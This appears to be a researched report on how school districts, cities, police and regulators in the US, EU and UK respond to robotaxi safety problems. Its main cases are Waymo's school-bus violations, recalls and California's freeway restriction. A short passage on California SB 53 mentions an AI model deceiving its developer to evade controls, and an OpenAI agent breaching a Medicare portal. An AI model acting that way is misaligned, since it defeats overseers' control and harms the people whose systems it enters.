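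On 5 November Waymo told Austin ISD that it had updated its software. On 20 November the district replied that the total had reached 19 violations, about 1.5 a week since the start of the school year, and that five had come after Waymo's letter. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) describes a Waymo passing a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. It gave the company until the end of that day to agree.

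Waymo refused, saying it disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. The five late violations were weaker evidence than the letter implied. NewsNation dates the latest to 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing the correction, so some or all of the cars involved may still have been running the old software. But the district had good reason to object to Waymo's decision to keep driving past school buses while it updated the fleet.

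### From the district's letter to a recall

The district had written only to Waymo, but NHTSA learned of the letter. On 24 November, the head of the agency's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped or would stop operating at those hours, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on 2 December to issue a recall, 12 days after the district's letter and eight days after the email.

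The next day NHTSA sent Waymo a formal demand for information, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which shows how much more a regulator can get than a school district can. The agency required Waymo to hand over video from 30 seconds before to 30 seconds after each potential violation, recordings of any remote assistance, and an explanation of the software's decisions. It also asked for every complaint, lawsuit and letter from a school district over the previous three years, and for the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Failure to answer promptly and fully could cost Waymo up to $27,874 per violation per day.

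Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles and listed 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, with no collisions. Every car already had the correction, but the filing put Waymo's explanation, with dates, on the public record and committed the company to a remedy that NHTSA could later test.

The district's influence is harder to measure. Waymo says its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Waymo decided to correct it one day after the district's first letter, which may be a coincidence. The letter of 20 November probably did more to bring about the recall, since NHTSA cited the letter's figure of 19 incidents in a message asking Waymo about a recall.

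### After the recall

In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two of its cars. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the total was 24, with the latest on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Waymo had updated every car weeks before these latest violations, so old software could no longer explain them.

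The violation on 12 January had a different cause from the one in the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an empty Waymo that was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The software correction could not have prevented the assistant's mistake. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop.

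Waymo's defence is that its cars do better than human drivers around school buses. Austin ISD had issued more than 7,000 citations that school year, and only 24 went to Waymo. The district's assistant police chief answered that about 98% of those cited in the first semester had not received a second citation. Neither figure shows who does better. The 98% figure compares individual drivers, who may each meet a school bus twice a week, with a fleet that meets them all day. The 24 out of 7,000 doesn't account for how few of Austin's cars are Waymos. A fair comparison needs the number of times each group encountered a stopped bus. NHTSA demanded that number from Waymo, but the district cannot count it for either group.

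The NTSB made the school district a party to its investigation, alongside Waymo. Parties supply information and help establish the facts, though the board alone determines the probable cause. This is an unusually strong position for an outsider, but the NTSB can only recommend changes. It later looked into another Austin case from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

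On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency had found that most of the school-bus incidents it knew of happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

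The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the fix may cover many more months and a larger fleet, so most incidents could have come after the fix even if each car had become much safer. Outsiders cannot check this because the filing marks the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). More than a year after its first letter, the district does not have its guarantee, and Waymo never agreed to stay off the roads at school-bus hours.

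Still, Austin got further than almost any individual could. It had a camera on every bus, a police force that could issue citations, and lawyers to write letters, while a parent with the same worry and no footage would have had only the complaint form. The fines can hardly have mattered to Waymo, since 24 citations at $300 each come to $7,200, but the citations provided a dated, official record that neither Waymo nor NHTSA could dismiss as somebody's impression.

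### California's channel for AI incidents

Outside transport, California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to run a channel where developers and members of the public can report a "critical safety incident" involving the most capable AI models. Each report includes the date, a short plain description, why the event qualifies, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of its model.

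The definition is narrow. It covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which almost certainly excludes the software in a robotaxi.

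Under these definitions, the OpenAI agent's breach of the Australian Medicare portal would probably not count, since nobody was reported hurt. It might count if the agent had deceived OpenAI to escape its controls, but only OpenAI could know whether it had.

The office "shall" review developers' reports but "may" review those from the public, so it can lawfully leave a citizen's report unread. A citizen's report may not start the developer's deadline either, because the developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and an allegation in a letter may not count as discovery. Under the Standing General Order, an allegation is enough to trigger the duty to report. There is no official count yet of how many people have used the channel, because the office will only start publishing anonymised annual summaries in 2027.

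### Article 85 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a broader complaint right, which has applied since August 2026. Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on the market. The complainant does not have to be a victim. The authority must take complaints into account when it plans its work and handle them under its own procedures. The European Parliament's 2023 draft would also have required the authority to tell complainants about the progress and outcome of their case, but the final article does not.

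The right to complain under Article 85 of the EU AI Act does not cover most of the vehicles and drones that endanger outsiders. Under Article 2(2), only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk AI in products that certain other EU laws already regulate, and Article 85 is not among them. Those laws cover the approval of cars, trucks and motorcycles, as well as civil aviation, including drones. A pedestrian in Hamburg therefore cannot use Article 85 to complain about a driverless car's software. She would have to go to the vehicle authorities, which consider complaints when choosing what to check but, as under Article 85, do not owe her a decision. She could in principle use Article 85 to complain about an AI system that controls traffic lights, because the Act treats that as high-risk in its own right.

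The 2026 amendments do not appear to have changed this. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal, the Digital Omnibus, would have added a provision on real-world testing, but not a right to complain, to the short list of provisions that apply to vehicles. The changes that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for a system like the traffic-light controller. Until then, a complaint about the controller's safety has little legal basis, because Article 85 requires an infringement and the main duties are not yet in force.

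The EU AI Act's complaint procedure is better suited to software agents. Someone whose website an agent has damaged can complain if she can identify a provision of the Act that the agent's provider broke. If the same company made both the agent and its underlying general-purpose model, the EU's AI Office, rather than a national authority, supervises the agent. Under Article 89, only downstream providers, the companies that build products on a model, have the right to complain about the model's provider. A person harmed by such a product can still write to the AI Office, but as with San Francisco's 311 form, she has no right to an answer.

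## Police notices and regulators' power to restrict a fleet

An outsider who files a complaint has to notice the danger, record it and persuade somebody to look. Officials can also act without a complaint, for example when a police officer sees a robotaxi break a traffic law or a licensing agency decides that a fleet is dangerous. In California, though, the police could do almost nothing about a driverless car's driving until July 2026.

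### A ticket with nobody to give it to

In September 2025 a Waymo made an illegal U-turn in front of police officers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco. They pulled the car over but couldn't write a ticket. A San Bruno sergeant told the news site Cheddar that police can leave a parking ticket with a car, but can only cite a human driver or operator for a moving violation. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesperson, explains in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) that such citations count against an individual's driving licence, so they require a licensed person. The San Bruno officers reported a "glitch" to Waymo and hoped the company would reprogram its cars.

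Waymo was fined when one of its cars stopped in a tour-bus space, but not when one turned illegally across traffic. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) puts the company's parking fines in San Francisco at nearly $1 million since January 2025, or about $115 a ticket.

State legislators tried to close the gap with Assembly Bill 1777. When the California State Assembly passed the bill in May 2024, it promised in a press release that police could cite companies "just like a human behind the wheel" (California State Assembly, 2024). Legislators dropped that power late in the process, according to Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn*. The bill kept a "notice of noncompliance", which officers have been able to issue since 1 July 2026 under rules the DMV adopted in April.

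### How a notice works

Under California DMV rules, an officer who observes an alleged violation of the Vehicle Code or a local traffic ordinance may write a notice. She records the date, time, place, licence plate and alleged violation, and confirms that the automated driving system was engaged. If she has stopped the car, she leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers or gives it to someone the company sends. Otherwise, she has 72 hours to send copies to the company and the DMV.

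The company must file the notice with the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. The deadline drops to 24 hours if the officer asks for priority review, which she may do if she reasonably believes the driving put others in danger. A company that misses either deadline risks having its permit restricted, suspended or revoked, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026).

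The DMV then reviews the incident and decides what the company must fix, if anything. It can demand camera footage and data on the car's speed and its braking and steering commands. Groveman told the Los Angeles Times that the DMV may restrict or suspend the permit of a company that cannot correct a problem or keeps repeating it.

After a traffic stop, the DMV relies on the accused company to forward the allegation. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, pointed out that police had no clear way to check that a notice had arrived. The deadline is also counted from receipt, so if police leave a notice in a car that then drives on, the countdown may not start until somebody finds it.

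### No fine and no points

The notices carry no fine, although newspapers have called them tickets. The California State Assembly briefing found no specified penalty and could not tell what the DMV would do with a notice. A human driver pays a fine and, after enough violations, loses her licence. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, observed that the notices replace both the fines and the licence points. Under Public.law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, a notice also creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company may dispute what happened.

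The last two provisions are reasonable, since one illegal U-turn proves little about a fleet. It is harder to justify never requiring the DMV to act, no matter how many notices police issue.

A fine might not have changed much anyway. Waymo's parking tickets in San Francisco rose from 589 in 2024 to 4,178 in 2025 despite the fines, though its fleet also grew. Losing its permit is a bigger threat to an operator, as it was for Cruise, but only if the DMV is willing to act.

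There is no public count of the notices issued since 1 July, though the California DMV has listed them among the safety data it wants companies to report. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) gives Waymo's parking fines to the dollar but no figure for notices, four months after they began. Without a count, outsiders can't tell how often police use the form or whether the DMV does anything with it.

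### Whether a bystander's video is enough

If a cyclist films a robotaxi running a red light and takes the video to the police, they probably won't issue a notice, because an officer has to observe the violation. The rules don't specify whether watching a recording counts.

She would do better to send the video to the DMV. The DMV may question a company after a credible report from the public, or one on a "publicly accessible" platform, which presumably includes social media. The company must make a good-faith effort to answer within a reasonable time, or faster if the DMV believes there may be an imminent hazard. The DMV can ask for video, the software version and a list of all similar incidents, and it can suspend the permit of a company that doesn't respond.

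This route could have helped Ben Fisher, the father in Noe Valley. It doesn't require a collision or an officer at the scene, and the DMV can ask for the sensor record that he couldn't see. But the department doesn't have to ask for it, or tell him what it learned. The rule that companies must keep sensor data for three years applies only after a collision, so anyone reporting a near miss has good reason to do it quickly.

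### Emergency lines and clearing an area

On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymos stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to a California State Assembly briefing. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and on one call they were on hold for 53 minutes. Eventually the mayor personally contacted Waymo's chief executive.

Since 1 July 2026, operators in California have had to staff a dedicated line for emergency officials and answer it within 30 seconds. An official standing beside a car must also be able to reach a remote worker within 30 seconds through a two-way voice link. Remote staff must be able to immobilize the car, let the official move it, or move it as the official directs.

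Officials can also send an electronic message telling a company to keep its cars out of an area, a tool known as emergency geofencing. The company has two minutes to send the instruction to its fleet, not two minutes to clear the area, as some news reports say. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that cars inside must leave and no others may enter, but gives no deadline for clearing the area. Local officials must tell the company in advance that they want to use the system, and the company then has 30 business days to send them what they need, so a town that first asks during a wildfire could wait about six weeks.

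Bystanders can't use any of these tools. Someone who sees a robotaxi blocking an ambulance can call 911 and hope that a dispatcher calls the operator.

The rules had an early test on the Fourth of July, when Waymos jammed San Francisco's streets three days after the emergency line became compulsory. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes a string of incidents, of which this was the most notorious, in which cars stalled, ran out of battery or needed towing. Requiring calls to be answered within 30 seconds does not ensure that a car with a flat battery gets moved.

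Four days later, on 8 July, NHTSA warned developers about obstructing emergency crews. Its letter (NHTSA, 2026) describes cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. NHTSA rejected the idea that these were rare "edge cases" and called the problem a "functional insufficiency", meaning roughly that the system's design is inadequate even when nothing has broken.

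California's emergency tools work only after an official has noticed the car and contacted the company, whereas NHTSA wants the car to recognize a fire scene by itself. That would help the crew more, but NHTSA's letter set no technical standard or deadline for the fix. The agency promised to meet with developers by the end of July and to take further enforcement action where needed. Later that month, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards on the subject.

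A fire chief in Arizona told Transport Topics (*Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*) that he wanted one procedure for every company's cars, because a crew with a four-minute response time can't look up which model it is facing. San Francisco wanted a signal on the outside of each car showing whether it was driving itself and whether it would stay put. According to SFMTA, the DMV accepted industry arguments and dropped the idea. The final rules require only an indicator inside the cabin.

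### The freeway restriction of November 2026

Before the April rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it had acted against just two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise. When Cruise's cars were blocking emergency crews in August 2023, the department had to get Cruise to agree to halve its fleet. Now it can limit the number of cars, the area, the type of road or the hours, or require a person on board. In November 2026 it used the new powers to take Waymo's driverless cars off California's freeways.

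Waymo had opened its freeway service there a year earlier. In April and May 2026, its cars had 13 construction-zone incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). One passenger told CBS News that his car sped up among the construction signs with police in pursuit, and that he told his fiancée they were going to die (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. It returned to the freeways in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*).

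On 5 November three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another Waymo tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that an officer swerved in front of the Waymo to slow it down. The DMV imposed the freeway restriction on 11 November and announced it on 17 November.

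The DMV must normally give 30 days' written notice before restricting a permit, but it can act immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard". According to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, the DMV based that finding on repeated incursions into active construction zones. The DMV also told CBS News that the November incidents came despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over the May incidents. The DMV had therefore already accepted one fix that failed to prevent further incidents.

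Waymo stressed that the incidents on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions. That is a weak defence against a finding about future danger, because road workers on foot have little protection if the next car doesn't stop. Waymo's crash record can't settle the question either, because the company's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. A regulator can act on a danger like this before anyone is hurt, whereas an injury suit requires an injury.

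It is less clear that police notices played any part. The Highway Patrol officers saw the car on Interstate 280 and could have written one, but public accounts of the restriction don't mention any. A local television station shared the video of the car the day before the DMV acted, which may have added to the pressure, though the department could have learned of the incident from the Highway Patrol.

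To get the restriction lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. The rules require only that the DMV be satisfied that the company has addressed the problem, and the DMV has given no timetable. Waymo could also ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. Only the company can demand a hearing, though a road worker who thinks the DMV is about to lift the restriction too early can write to it.

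The DMV's authority ends at the state line, but Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. People there got the same protection, though no official ordered it and Waymo can end it at any time.

Shortly after the restriction, Waymo filed two more recalls, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other concerned intersections where a person directs traffic. It followed a collision involving an officer directing traffic, and Waymo had already sent out an update. Under the April rules, an open federal recall of automated driving software is itself a ground for immediately suspending the cars it covers. The DMV could therefore have gone further, but it has let Waymo keep driving on city streets.

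### Britain's authorised companies and inspectors

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a self-driving vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how it drives. Where nobody on board is in charge, as in a robotaxi, the service also needs a licensed operator.

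If the car does something that would be an offence for a human driver, the British government can order the company to make changes, fine it, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. It can also issue a redress notice, which requires the company to put right the harm to other people. A California notice of noncompliance includes no fine or redress, so on paper the British scheme offers outsiders more. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give false safety information or withhold it, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. That offence seems well suited to a case like Cruise's.

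The Act provides for statutory inspectors, who are to investigate incidents involving authorised vehicles and can enter premises and demand evidence. Much like the NTSB in the United States, they are meant to find out what went wrong and reduce future risk, not to assign blame. A pedestrian can send them information but has no right to make them open an investigation.

Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but the scheme depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would bring forward permits for pilot passenger services without a driver to spring 2026 and start the full scheme in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the authorisations, company sanctions and inspectors are still to come, and a pedestrian who meets a pilot robotaxi in London has to rely on the police and older traffic law.

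## Objecting to permits and rules before deployment

Outsiders can also object before autonomous cars are deployed, while an authority is still deciding whether to allow them. In California, the DMV approves where and under what conditions a company's cars may drive, and the CPUC then decides whether they may carry paying passengers there. Any person or organisation can protest through the CPUC's procedure, and its staff must address the protest in writing.

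### How an advice letter works

A robotaxi company applies to the CPUC by sending an advice letter, a type of filing that the commission adapted from its rules for utilities. A company that wants to start charging for driverless rides files a Tier 3 letter. Staff draft a resolution and the commissioners vote on it. If the company later changes its operations in a way that materially affects its passenger safety plan, for instance by entering a new region, it files a Tier 2 letter. Staff decide on that letter themselves, checking "as a technical matter" whether the request falls within what the commission has already authorized. The commissioners therefore voted publicly on Waymo's service in San Francisco, where it began, but only staff reviewed its expansion to later cities.

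The passenger safety plan explains how the company will protect its riders. It must cover hostile people inside or outside the car, how riders find and board the right vehicle, how they contact the company during a ride, complaints, and access for disabled passengers. It barely addresses pedestrians and neighbours.

Anyone who objects has 20 days from the filing. The commission's rulebook for advice letters, General Order 96-B, allows six grounds:

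1. The company did not give proper notice of the letter.
2. The request would violate a statute or commission order, or has no basis in the one the company relies on.
3. The letter contains material errors or omissions.
4. The same request is already pending in a formal proceeding.
5. The request needs a formal hearing or is otherwise unsuitable for an advice letter.
6. The request is unjust, unreasonable or discriminatory, as long as deciding this would not reopen an earlier order.

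A protester may not object on policy grounds to a request that follows existing rules. The company can reply to the protests, and staff can suspend the letter while they investigate or ask for more information. They then issue a disposition, a written decision with reasons. Certain stakeholders can ask the commissioners to review it, but under CPUC guidance, an approval remains in effect while they wait.

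Waymo has filed four of these letters, and the commission or its staff approved all of them.

| Main area | Filed | Approved | Days | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | 12 Dec 2022 | 10 Aug 2023 | 241 | San Francisco agencies protested and later sued |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 19 Jan 2024 | 1 Mar 2024 | 42 | Protesters asked for a review, and the commissioners upheld the approval on 20 June |
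| More of the Peninsula, including San José | 26 Mar 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 | No protests |
| San Diego, Sacramento, Oakland, Long Beach and others | 28 Jan 2026 | 14 Aug 2026 | 198 | Two protests |

The review of the Los Angeles approval took 111 days, and Waymo was free to operate throughout.

### The San Diego protests

The DMV approved Waymo's largest expansion in November 2025, along with a new vehicle called the Ojai. Anyone following the DMV's announcements had almost ten weeks to prepare before the advice letter arrived. Protests were then due by 17 February 2026, a deadline that a city could easily miss if it wasn't watching the commission's filings.

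CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) reports two protests. One came from the San Diego Metropolitan Transit System (MTS), which runs the region's buses and trolleys and regulates its taxis. The other came from MTS's Taxicab Advisory Committee.

The MTS was concerned that Waymos might stop on streets or trolley tracks and hold up buses, trolleys and the transport service for disabled people, citing the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 as an example. It also argued that Waymos would hurt the taxi trade, and that cities and counties should have a say in whether robotaxis operate there at all. The taxi committee warned of lost jobs and small businesses, complained that taxis face local oversight that their new competitors would escape, and asked the commission to reject the letter.

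A week after the deadline, Waymo (2026) replied that neither protester had disputed that its application was complete or its passenger safety plan adequate, and that no other local agency in the new territory had objected. It also counted 111 organisations behind the 29 letters supporting it. Some, such as the California Bicycle Coalition and Mothers Against Drunk Driving, speak for people whom robotaxis put at risk or might protect. Others, including the National Federation of the Blind of California, represent people who can't drive and stand to gain from the service.

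The staff rejected every objection. They held that competition with taxis and local control were general policy matters that belonged in the commission's rulemaking on autonomous vehicles. They also held that the blocked trolley tracks concerned safe operation on public roads, which was the DMV's responsibility. None of the objections fit the six grounds, so the staff did not have to decide whether any of them was true.

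The objection about the tracks got a poor result. Waymos had stalled across San Francisco only a few weeks earlier, so the danger the MTS described was not hypothetical, but the staff sent the objection to an agency that had approved the expansion before the protest period began.

The MTS might have done better by objecting about the risk to passengers. A passenger in a Waymo that has stopped on a trolley line is also in danger, and the MTS could have claimed that the safety plan failed to explain how Waymo would protect her. That claim would have alleged an omission, which falls under the third ground. It might still have failed, but the staff would have had to look at the plan to answer it.

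The staff did ask Waymo about something similar on 1 May, when they requested more information on rider safety during operational disruptions and on how Waymo stops children from riding alone, which was also the subject of a separate complaint. In a supplement on 15 May, Waymo described its incident response teams and its messages to riders in a major disruption. For minors, it described age requirements for accounts, detection inside the car, and enforcement of its terms of service. The staff opened a second protest period, shortened to ten days, and received eight supportive responses and no protests. They were satisfied with the answers and approved the expansion on 14 August.

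The disposition does not attribute the question about disruptions to the MTS's protest, and the power cut was so well known that the staff could easily have thought to ask about it themselves. If the protest had any effect, it made Waymo describe its procedures but did not limit where it could operate or how many cars it could run.

### What the taxi interest does to the objection

Taxi drivers have good reason to fear losing customers to robotaxis, but that is a different risk from being hit by one. The MTS regulates taxis, and two of its three concerns were about the taxi trade or local power over it, which made it easier to treat the protest as a defence of an existing business. Waymo would have found it harder to point to an economic motive if a pedestrian group or a hospital had filed instead.

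A blocked trolley delays its passengers, so the objection about the tracks holds whatever the motive for raising it. The MTS probably knows more than anyone else in San Diego about how a stopped car affects its network. It could have filed the track objection separately, with figures for how many passengers use each junction, and left the question of taxis to the committee.

Under the commission's rules, though, a purer motive or more letters would not have changed the result. The 29 supporters also argued mostly about policy, such as safer roads and better access for disabled people, but their letters did not have to meet the six grounds because they were not asking the staff to refuse anything.

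### San Francisco in court

When Waymo first applied to charge for driverless rides, San Francisco's transport agencies filed a protest arguing that the California Public Utilities Commission should expand the service in steps, collect more data and set performance targets. The commission ruled that these were not proper grounds for a protest and treated the filing as an ordinary response.

By August 2023 the San Francisco fire department had 55 written reports of Waymo and Cruise driverless cars interfering with its work. Some cars had blocked fire stations or driven into emergency scenes. SFMTA's *San Francisco's Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19144* (2023) reports that the city logged nearly 600 incidents of all kinds between June 2022 and June 2023. The fire chief testified that her crews "cannot be paying attention to an autonomous vehicle when we've got ladders to throw". She also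 said that a fire can double in size in one minute. Waymo said it took an average of ten minutes to retrieve a stuck car, based on its own count of 58 such events.

The companies did not have to report these events at the time, so the city's figures covered only those that someone happened to report. The figures are useful evidence that the problem existed but much weaker evidence of how often it occurred per mile, which a court would later want to know.

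On 10 August 2023, after hours of public comment, the commission approved Waymo's service and an expansion by Cruise. It promised to "engage with stakeholders" and reminded cities that they could issue traffic tickets (Los Angeles Times, 2023), though for driverless cars that meant little more than parking tickets.

The city asked for a stay and a new hearing. It argued that the informal advice letter procedure was inadequate for such a controversial decision, and that the commission had failed in its legal duty to protect the public as well as passengers and should have reviewed the environmental effects. After the DMV suspended Cruise's permits that October, the commission stayed Cruise's expansion but left Waymo's approval in place.

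San Francisco challenged the Waymo approval in the California Court of Appeal and lost on 14 January 2025. According to *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion in Issuing a Driverless AV Deployment*, a summary of *City and County of San Francisco v. Public Utilities Commission* by the law firm Perkins Coie, the court presumed the commission's findings to be correct and would reverse its decision only if "no reasonable person could reach the conclusions it did". Under that standard, a city can lose even if the judges would have decided differently.

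The city mainly argued that the commission had considered only passenger safety and ignored everyone else on the street. The court answered that the commission's 2020 rules had left road safety to the DMV because the DMV was responsible for it and knew far more about it. Nobody had challenged those rules when they were made, so the commission did not have to reconsider them for one permit. The city also objected to the use of an advice letter, but the 2020 rules had authorized it, and courts rarely interfere with the commission's choice of procedure.

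The city disputed that Waymo had a good safety record, but the court found the reported incidents few and relatively minor. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo's San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court's Safety Nod* (2025) adds that the judges rejected a comparison with human crash rates as an "extrapolated number" that rested on limited data and did not account for factors such as whether the human drivers were in rural areas. The city also pointed to traffic violations, but the commission refuses or revokes a carrier's permit only for "repeated or egregious" violations, and the court considered Waymo's isolated.

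The court was right to be wary of the crash comparison, and Waymo's later injury figures support that caution. Its answer on public safety is harder on outsiders. The city lost partly because it had not challenged a policy in 2020, before driverless cars were carrying paying passengers in San Francisco and before the fire department had any reports to show. Outsiders have to dispute the commission's policy during a rulemaking, when the danger is still hypothetical and few people are paying attention.

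### The 2026 rulemaking

The commission opened a new rulemaking on robotaxi passenger service on 28 August 2025 (CPUC, 2025), giving outsiders another chance to object. Commission staff told the San Diego protesters to raise their policy objections there. Formal parties, including cities, unions, airports and companies, filed detailed comments. Members of the public could write in through the commission's website, and three did, all asking for transparency about the services it was authorizing.

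CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal published on 4 September, left the protest system almost untouched. A company that already runs a paid driverless service would still need a Tier 2 letter to expand, and the six grounds would stay as they were. Some smaller changes mattered to outsiders:

- **Operating areas.** Companies in two more of the commission's programmes would have to publish a map and list of the cities they serve, the hours, types of road, weather conditions and speeds. They would have to send updates within one business day of the DMV approving a change. San Francisco's county transport authority had wanted notice in advance.
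- **New vehicles.** A paid driverless service adding a new type of vehicle would have to file a Tier 2 letter, which gives outsiders a chance to protest.
- **Exemptions.** Staff could grant certain exemptions from vehicle rules without a commission vote. The commission said that nobody had contested these exemptions so far.
- **Returning from suspension.** Once the DMV restored a company's permit, commission staff could restore its passenger authority. A union group had asked for public input and the approval of local agencies, but the proposal included neither.

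When a company first applies, it must attest to 30 days of driving on Californian roads. Los Angeles's transport department had asked the commission to require a new attestation when a company adds a new type of road, such as freeways. The commission declined because established companies already have experience on the road. The request looks more important after November's freeway incidents, because Waymo's trouble with construction zones suggests that experience on city streets may not carry over to freeways. However, a 30-day requirement might not have prevented the incidents, since they came months after Waymo opened its freeway service.

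The commissioners adopted the decision 5–0 on 3 December 2026, with some changes, according to *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026), a report from Teslarati, a site that mainly covers Tesla. The final version kept the wider disclosure of operating areas over the objections of several companies. The proposal would have required staff to publish every airport's written permission, but the final version made this optional.

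Airports still have the power that San Diego's protesters wanted for cities. A robotaxi company can't serve an airport's terminals without the airport's consent. There is some reason for this difference, since an airport controls its own property and a city doesn't own its residents' right to travel. But airports can also use the need for consent to negotiate over congestion, emergency access and where cars stop, the same problems the MTS raised about the streets.

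### Federal exemptions for cars without manual controls

US safety standards assume a human driver, so a company that wants to sell a car without mirrors or pedals may also need a federal exemption from NHTSA. For the ordinary temporary exemption, the agency must publish the application, invite comments and, if it grants the request, publish its reasons. Anyone can comment, wherever they live.

In 2020, after taking public comments the year before, NHTSA used this procedure to let Nuro, a delivery company, deploy up to 5,000 small vehicles with no room for a driver. The exemption was easy to defend because the vehicles carried no people for a windscreen to protect. NHTSA's conditions did more for outsiders, requiring Nuro to report on how the vehicles performed and to reach out to the communities where it would use them.

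A separate exemption for research and demonstrations does not require public comment. Zoox received one in August 2025 for its robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA can therefore allow a vehicle onto the road before inviting outsiders to comment on its design.

### Who should decide

Cities know which junctions a stopped car will block, and their bus drivers and fire crews deal with the consequences. Under the present system, cities bear costs that neither the company nor the state has to pay. The MTS's governing board passed a resolution supporting its protest. Agencies in Los Angeles, Santa Monica and San Francisco have asked the commission for more public information about where the cars may go.

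The CPUC gave its main reason for refusing cities a veto in its *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2020). San Francisco had proposed limiting robotaxis to trials run with local authorities. According to Waymo's reply to the San Diego protests, the commission feared "a patchwork of local regulations" and did not want each city to set the terms of any service on its streets. A car going from Oakland to Berkeley crosses a city boundary within minutes, and a company would struggle to run a regional service if each council imposed its own fleet limit or hours.

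Local control could also lead to more deaths if it keeps out robotaxis that are safer than the drivers they replace. A council might block them because of pressure from taxi owners. Critics of regulation think there is already enough delay. R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California* (2026), an opinion piece from a free-market think tank, calls California notorious for slow and bureaucratic permitting.

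These arguments work well against a veto, but much less well against smaller powers. A city could receive 60 days' notice of an expansion, get the company's stoppage data for its own streets, or require cars to avoid a trolley crossing during a power cut. None of these powers would stop a car from driving between Oakland and Berkeley. The commission already accepts one local exception, for airports, and the system still works.

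Federal law also preempts some state rules. A state may not keep its own safety standard for an aspect of a vehicle's performance that a federal standard covers, unless the two are identical. This leaves states room to license driverless cars where no federal standard covers how well the software drives. In 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have stopped states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated driving systems. The bill stalled in the Senate, but similar proposals have come before Congress several times since.

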